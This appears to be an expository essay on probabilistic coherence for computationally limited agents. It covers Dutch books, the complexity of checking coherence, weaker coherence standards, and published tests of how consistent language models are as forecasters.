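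They proved that this problem is NP-complete. If a list of m probabilities is coherent, some distribution that matches it uses at most m + 1 combinations of truth values, so a proposed solution is quick to check. But the problem is at least as hard as satisfiability, because a list that gives every clause a probability of 100% is coherent exactly when all the clauses can be true together. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can tell coherent lists from incoherent ones in every case.

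An agent could avoid this check by deriving all its probabilities from one coherent description, such as a Bayesian network, which gives the probability of each value of a variable given the values of a few others. The agent would then have to calculate other probabilities from the network. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that doing this exactly is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating conditional probabilities is also NP-hard, even with a permitted error of 49 percentage points.

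This is because good enough estimates would solve satisfiability. Take a network in which 100 fair coins set the variables of a formula and a final node records whether the formula is true. An algorithm estimates, to within 49 percentage points, the probability that the first variable is true given that the formula is true. It sets the variable to true if the estimate is above 50%, and to false otherwise. If every solution makes the variable false, the correct probability is 0, so the estimate is at most 49% and the algorithm chooses correctly. The same reasoning applies if every solution makes it true, and otherwise either choice is safe. The algorithm then repeats this for each remaining variable, conditioning on the values already chosen. After 100 estimates it has a complete assignment, which satisfies the formula if any assignment does.

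Both results concern the worst case, and they matter only when an agent has to respect probabilities or evidence that it did not choose. Otherwise, an agent can be coherent about every formula built from 100 variables with little computation. It can randomly assign true or false to each variable, repeat this 1,000 times, and use the fraction of assignments that make a formula true as that formula's probability. This approach fails for mathematics because, if the variables stand for sentences such as "271 divides 7614829", only one assignment is possible, and the agent has not done the calculation needed to find it.

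Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence* that no program, even with unlimited time, can compute a coherent assignment of probabilities for a theory as rich as Peano arithmetic, since it would have to be certain of every theorem. Suppose a program P could compute one. A programmer could then write a program D that runs P on the sentence "D outputs 0", then outputs 1 if the probability is above 50% and 0 otherwise. D always stops, so Peano arithmetic can prove what it outputs by listing its steps. If P gives the sentence more than 50%, D outputs 1, so the axioms refute the sentence and P should have given it 0. If P gives it 50% or less, D outputs 0, so the sentence is a theorem and P should have given it 1. This argument doesn't apply to a logical inductor, because its prices become coherent only in the limit.

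### Two bets on the number plate

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.24 to "7614829 is prime" and, in a separate conversation, 0.60 to "7614829 has a prime factor below 2,760". Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 2,759.5, so exactly one of the two sentences is true. Ann knows this but has not tried dividing the number by anything. She buys a ticket on each sentence from the agent, for 24 cents and 60 cents, and each ticket pays one dollar if its sentence is true. The tickets cost her 84 cents in total and exactly one of them pays, so she gains 16 cents.

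Ben has discovered that 271 divides the number. He sells the agent a ticket on "prime" for 24 cents and buys a ticket on the factor for 60, gaining 64 cents. The table shows what each of them could gain if the agent changed its prices.

| Price of "prime" | Price of "has a factor below 2,760" | Ann's sure gain | Ben's sure gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.32 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.64 |
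| 0.24 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Losing to Ben doesn't show that the agent is irrational. He has done 58 divisions, and anyone who has not found the factor would lose to him at any price between 0 and 1. The agent is like someone who bets on a coin toss against a person who has already seen the result. It should avoid betting with Ben, but his profit is no evidence that 24% was a bad estimate for the work the agent had done.

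The agent could more easily have avoided losing to Ann. The fact she uses has a one-line proof: if both factors of a number were larger than its square root, their product would be larger than the number. She knows nothing about 7614829 that the agent doesn't know. An agent that can do trial division could have found the conflict with less effort than it spent on dividing, if it had thought to compare the two answers.

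Removing the conflict would also make the agent more accurate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier theorem that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones improves their Brier score whatever the facts are. Here the nearest coherent pair is 0.32 and 0.68. For numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, switching to this pair would lower the average penalty per question from 0.195 to 0.189. Switching to 0.24 and 0.76 would lower it to 0.182. The agent can't identify this better pair from coherence alone, because it also has to know that it calculated the 24% and guessed the 60%.

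### Weaker standards of coherence

In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) ask how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing. They group earlier answers to Savage's challenge into two strategies. One loosens the rule that an agent with probabilities for some sentences must have them for all logical combinations of those sentences. The other, from I. J. Good, imagines an assistant who withholds part of the question.

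Hacking's proposal that only proved implications should constrain an agent belongs with the loosening strategy. Under his rule, the agent may keep its prices of 0.24 and 0.60 until it proves the fact about square roots. The rule is less clear when an agent has proved several facts but has not combined them. Suppose an agent has proved, for each pair of the digits 3, 7 and 9, that the smallest prime factor of some large number cannot end in both. It gives each ending a probability of 50%. Any two of these probabilities add up to 100%, which is consistent with what the agent has proved about that pair. Yet a bettor can sell the agent a $1 ticket on each ending for a total of $1.50 and pay out at most $1.

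To settle such cases, the rule needs a limit on how many facts the agent must combine. Dragonevskiy sets one by considering only bettors whose bets involve at most k sentences at a time. For a fixed k, checking that no such bettor can make more than a stated profit takes polynomial time, while checking for full coherence is NP-complete. With 100 sentences, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, but about 17 trillion sets of ten. The example of the three endings passes this check at k = 2 but fails at k = 3.

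Gaifman (2004) confined an agent's probabilities to a limited collection of sentences, with only the logical connections the agent has the resources to handle. The ordinary laws of probability apply within the collection. If it contains both sentences about the number plate but not the fact that connects them, all four combinations of true and false count as possible, so 0.24 and 0.60 are coherent. This describes the agent's situation fairly, but Ann still wins 16 cents. The collection also has to be small, because five unconnected sentences allow a manageable 32 combinations of true and false, but fifty allow about 10¹⁵.

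Good's imaginary assistant, the Statistician's Stooge, knows the exact question but passes on only part of it. In the number-plate example, the Stooge would tell the statistician only that a seven-digit number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The statistician can then reason perfectly and still give a 24% probability that it is prime, because the missing fact, which number it is, is now empirical. A perfect reasoner also knows the theorem about square roots, so it gives a 76% probability that the factor exists, and Ann cannot profit.

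This produces sensible figures, but the real agent has seen the number. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that the device violates the principle of total evidence, under which people should use everything they know. The reference-class problem also arises again, because someone has to decide what the Stooge withholds.

Seidenfeld and colleagues instead propose measuring how incoherent an agent is. Multiplying the stakes makes any nonzero sure loss as large as one likes (*From Prompts to Posteriors*, 2026), so they divide the loss by the size of the bets. Ann gains 16 cents on two one-dollar tickets, a rate of 0.08 per dollar. This is also the smallest amount by which the agent would have to move its prices, since 0.24 and 0.60 become coherent if each rises by 0.08. Dividing by the most that the agent could lose on the two tickets taken separately, $1.16, gives about 0.14, so rates are comparable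 only if they use the same divisor.

Such a rate can show when an agent learns by thinking. When the agent proves the fact about square roots and raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.76, its rate against Ann falls to zero. But the rate depends on what the bettor is allowed to know. Against an opponent who knows all of mathematics, the rate of incoherence for a single decidable sentence equals the size of the agent's error, so it can't distinguish a careless agent from one that has more work to do.

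An agent can also avoid a sure loss by quoting a range. Dragonevskiy restates a 1991 result of Peter Walley's, that ranges avoid a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of probabilities fits inside them. Suppose the agent would buy a ticket on "prime" at 24 cents or less and sell one at 40 cents or more, and that its limits for the factor ticket are 60 and 76 cents. Ann would then have to pay $1.16 to buy both tickets. But wider ranges are less informative, and an agent that stays coherent by quoting 0 to 1 for everything gives no information at all.

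### Simple checks on language models

Consistency tests treat a model's stated probabilities as betting prices and check whether someone could make a guaranteed profit by trading at them. Researchers can use these tests on unsettled questions because they don't need to know the right answers. Most published tests concern events, such as elections or share prices, rather than mathematical sentences. The same laws of probability apply to both, and checking them requires a calculation on the probabilities the model has stated.

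In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models departed from the laws of probability in systematic, human-like ways. When a model judged the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events of moderate probability and least near 0 and 1. They connect this pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement in which a person imagines a few cases, finds the share in which the event happens, and moves that estimate towards 50%.

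On this theory, some incoherence would come directly from limited computation. Suppose a person estimates an event's probability by imagining eight cases and adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The estimate averages 14% for an event that happens in 5% of cases and 18% for one that happens in 10%. If two mutually exclusive events each happen in 5% of cases, their average estimates add up to 28%, but the average estimate for "one or the other" is 18%. With 98 imagined cases instead of eight, the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to one.

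In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to forecasts of events in mid-2024. They took questions from prediction websites and news articles, used a model to write logically related ones, and asked for each probability in a separate query. They gave most forecasters 500 sets of questions per check. A forecaster failed a set if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed each of five checks.

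| Check | What coherence requires | Failed, website questions | Failed, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same | 56% | 53% |
| Implication | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 18% |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

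The lower failure rates for implication and conjunction do not show that the model understood those relations better. They are inequalities, which leave room for sloppy estimates, whereas the other three laws require an exact match. The way Paleka and colleagues score violations also penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. They value the bets as a certain kind of automated market would, which gives a negation violation of

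V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

where p and q are the probabilities given to a claim and its negation. Giving 50% and 60% scores about 0.01. Giving 89% and 1% misses a total of 100% by the same ten points but scores about 0.057. The agent's prices for the number plate score 0.03, so it would fail too.

More consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. On the website questions, violations of the conditional law had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so passing the negation check is weak evidence of accuracy.

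Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and moves the answers to the nearest consistent set. This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably make it more consistent on other checks or more accurate. The adjusted answers can also still conflict. If a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording and 70% to a rewording of that, averaging each answer with the next changes the first two to about 55% and 65%, although both should be the same. Repeating the adjustment on its own output reduces the conflict, but each round of adjusting a question against its negation doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds require sixteen.

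### Larger sets of bets

A model can pass every consistency check on pairs of its answers even when bets that use more of those answers would guarantee it a loss. A set of bets that guarantees one side a profit is called a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) searched for the best possible set of bets against whole panels of forecasts. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and asked about the next day's return. They used four ranges of return, which give 14 events such as "in the lowest range" or "in either middle range", and asked about each event in a separate session. The experiments covered 100 combinations of share and date and collected 365,100 answers.

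In one case, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B assigned probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges, but 81.67% to the combined range. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the two ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range gains 1.1 cents whatever happens. On average, the guaranteed gain per dollar of tickets was about 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and about 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

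Andrews and Sarkar then varied how they questioned GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about all 14 events in one query almost eliminated the incoherence. Asking about an event and its opposite together reduced it, while pairing less closely related events increased it. Averaging five answers to each question helped only slightly, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. The incoherence is therefore hard to explain by a few random samples, at least for this model.

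Irrelevant remarks could increase the sure gain about tenfold. Telling the model that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made its forecasts significantly less coherent. A remark that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70% was among the worst. Telling the model to count how many past returns fell in each range and then adjust also made its forecasts much less coherent, but giving it the counts made them more coherent.

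Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on a law that connects a question with an unstated explanation. For example, a newspaper reports that a factory will not close, and its record leaves it unclear whether the paper is careful or careless. Taking into account all the reports, there is a 25.8% chance that it is careful. The probability of closure is 11.4% if it is and 37.4% if it is not, so the overall probability must be

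0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The models answered each of these questions separately. Potash compared the direct answer with the one implied by the parts, on a logarithmic scale where a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. He also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from conflicts that persist across wordings.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
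|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap gives extra weight to large conflicts, so a model with large conflicts on a few questions can have a persistent gap above its average. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were typically within two percentage points of perfect consistency. The persistent-gap estimates are rough, and those for Claude Opus 5.5, Grok and GLM are compatible with zero. Nearly all the models' probabilities for the possible explanations added up to about 100%, so the simplest checks would have missed these conflicts.

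All seven models were almost perfectly consistent when the prompt for an artificial problem stated every number. The gap between a model's direct answer and the one built from the parts was largest when the model had to interpret words such as "usually" and combine several linked claims. Answers with a gap above 0.5 had an average error two to five times that of answers with a gap of 0.1 or less. A large gap was therefore a useful warning, but it did not show which answer to trust. Gemini's direct answers were usually worse than those built from the parts, while DeepSeek's were usually better.

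### Beliefs that drift in a predictable direction

Coherence also applies to an agent's beliefs at different times. A coherent agent doesn't expect its probability to rise or fall on average. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this property to test how language models learn from data in a prompt. If a model learns as a coherent reasoner would, filling in missing data with its own guesses should not change its predictions on average. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) report in *Martingale Score* that the results went against the idea that models learn this way.

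He and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning drifts. A separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at each stage. They then fitted the line

change in belief = M × (earlier belief) + constant.

For a coherent agent, M is zero. If M is 0.1, a model's estimate that starts at 80% moves upwards by 6 percentage points more per step than one that starts at 20%. He and colleagues tested 54 combinations of six models, three instructions and three kinds of question. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of them. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts of events, 0.086 for decisions on academic papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Oddly, the three exceptions all involved decisions on papers with instructions to stick to the first view.

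In forecasting, combinations with a larger M also had worse Brier scores, so the drift was not simply the model becoming more confident as it worked out the answer. Random errors in rating the earlier belief would push M below zero, so they cannot explain the positive values. However, the models are from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the questions was mathematical. An agent with a record of such drift could correct its opening estimate for it without further reasoning.

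### Which incoherence limited computation excuses

In the earlier example of the product of two random 150-digit primes, suppose an agent assigns 25% to each of the four possible last digits of the smaller factor. All four probabilities are incoherent by the standard of Peano arithmetic, which proves that one of the digits is correct and the other three are wrong. The person who chose the primes could exploit this with a bet that is certain to win, but no known fast method finds that bet from the product alone. The agent's limited computation therefore fully excuses the incoherence.

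Now suppose the agent gives the four endings probabilities of 25%, 25%, 25% and 35%. These add up to 110%, which a bettor can notice and exploit without knowing how to factor anything. An agent that can read the question has enough computing power to avoid this mistake. A reasonable test is therefore whether an opponent with the same information as the agent, and no more computing power, could find the winning bets. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this test applies to the agent's current answers.

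The test doesn't always give a clear result, because a conflict can be easy to see between two particular answers but hard to find among thousands. An agent can't check each answer against every question it might be asked later, and it may not remember what it said in other conversations. These limits excuse many conflicts between distant topics, but not a failure to make the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. The agent could check for that by asking itself the opposite question before answering, which roughly doubles the work.

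The missing check would often take little computation compared with what the language models already use. Potash's check needs five answers when there are two possible explanations. Five answers from GPT-6.1 Sol took about 2,000 reasoning tokens, an eighth of what DeepSeek V4-Pro used for one answer. The comparison is loose because a token takes more computation in some models than in others. Within each model, though, gaps were no larger or smaller for wordings of the same question that led to longer reasoning.

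Incoherent beliefs can have little to do with computation, as one of DeepSeek's mistakes shows. The model was asked for the probability that a battery on a slow charger would keep most of its capacity. The correct answer was 60.5%, and in separate answers the model correctly gave every quantity needed to calculate it. When asked directly, however, it answered a slightly different question and gave 67.35%, the share among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly.

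Training better explains many inconsistencies that take little computation to detect. Dragonevskiy imagines a collection of texts by two authors who disagree about a claim and tend to write in different styles. If style predicts the author 80% of the time, a model that perfectly predicts the text will give the claim a probability of 80% in one style and 20% in the other. Someone who buys a $1 bet on the claim at 20 cents and sells it at 80 gains 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger network would not remove this gap, because the model is already predicting the text as well as possible. Style helps the model predict which author wrote a text, but a user's choice of wording is no evidence about whether the claim is true.

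Dragonevskiy's experiments fit this account but do not prove it. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave noticeably different probabilities when asked for "yes" or "no" in Russian and for "true" or "false" in English. A bettor could exploit the difference for an average sure gain of 15 cents per dollar of tickets. Typical incoherence on negations was 0.28 after further training that penalised only wrong answers, and 0.0015 when the training also penalised a bettor's profits. Accuracy on new facts was 83.2% without the added penalty and 84.8% with it. The network stayed the same size, so each answer took the same computation as before, which means the model had always had enough to keep a claim and its negation consistent.

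Some incoherence may still come from limited computation. Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when they added questions that linked two shares or several days, and Potash found the most where a model had to combine several uncertain steps. Neither experiment varied computation while keeping everything else fixed, so the extra incoherence could equally come from a missing method.

### Testing models and talking about what they believe

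A useful test of coherence would report conflicts that take little computation to find separately from those that take a lot. For the product of two primes, the first part of the test checks whether the model's probabilities for the four endings add up to 100% and whether rewording the question changes them. The second part compares the model's answers with the factors, which only the tester knows. A model that passes the first part but is wrong about the factors has done as well as anyone could expect. Combining both parts into a single score would penalize it for failing to factor the number.

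Coherence checks should also be paired with a measure of accuracy. A model that assigns 50% to every statement passes the negation and rewording checks, and a model that assigns full probability to one consistent but false story passes every check. When Dragonevskiy trained a model to keep a bettor from profiting, without enough correction from known facts, half the runs produced a model of one of these two kinds. The larger Qwen2.5-7B had almost no incoherence on the main measure before this training, but it also gave most of its answers with near certainty, including many about fictional people and places.

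Asking the same questions separately and then together also helps identify why a model's answers conflict. If the conflicts disappear when the model sees all the questions at once, as they nearly did for GPT-OSS-120B, the model can make its answers consistent but wasn't doing so across sessions. If they remain, the model may lack the method or the computation. Rewording the questions helps too. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap in Potash's test, but GLM's answers mostly varied around the consistent values, so averaging several of them should help. Gemini's conflicts tended to persist after rewording, so averaging would not remove them.

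These results make it risky to infer what a model believes from one answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when a model's reports are incoherent, either its underlying beliefs break the laws of probability or the method of asking doesn't measure them accurately. A model might also have no settled probability until a question prompts it to produce one. Behaviour alone doesn't always distinguish these cases, but the bettor profits in all three.

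GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities for share prices are more coherent within a single query than across many sessions. Whether this holds for mathematics is unknown, since adding up the probabilities of 14 events is much simpler than keeping track of what a set of axioms implies. Someone relying on a model's probability for a conjecture can ask about the conjecture's negation and best-known consequences in the same query, then repeat the query in different words. If its answers for the conjecture range from 24% to 40%, that range describes the model's opinion better than any single figure.
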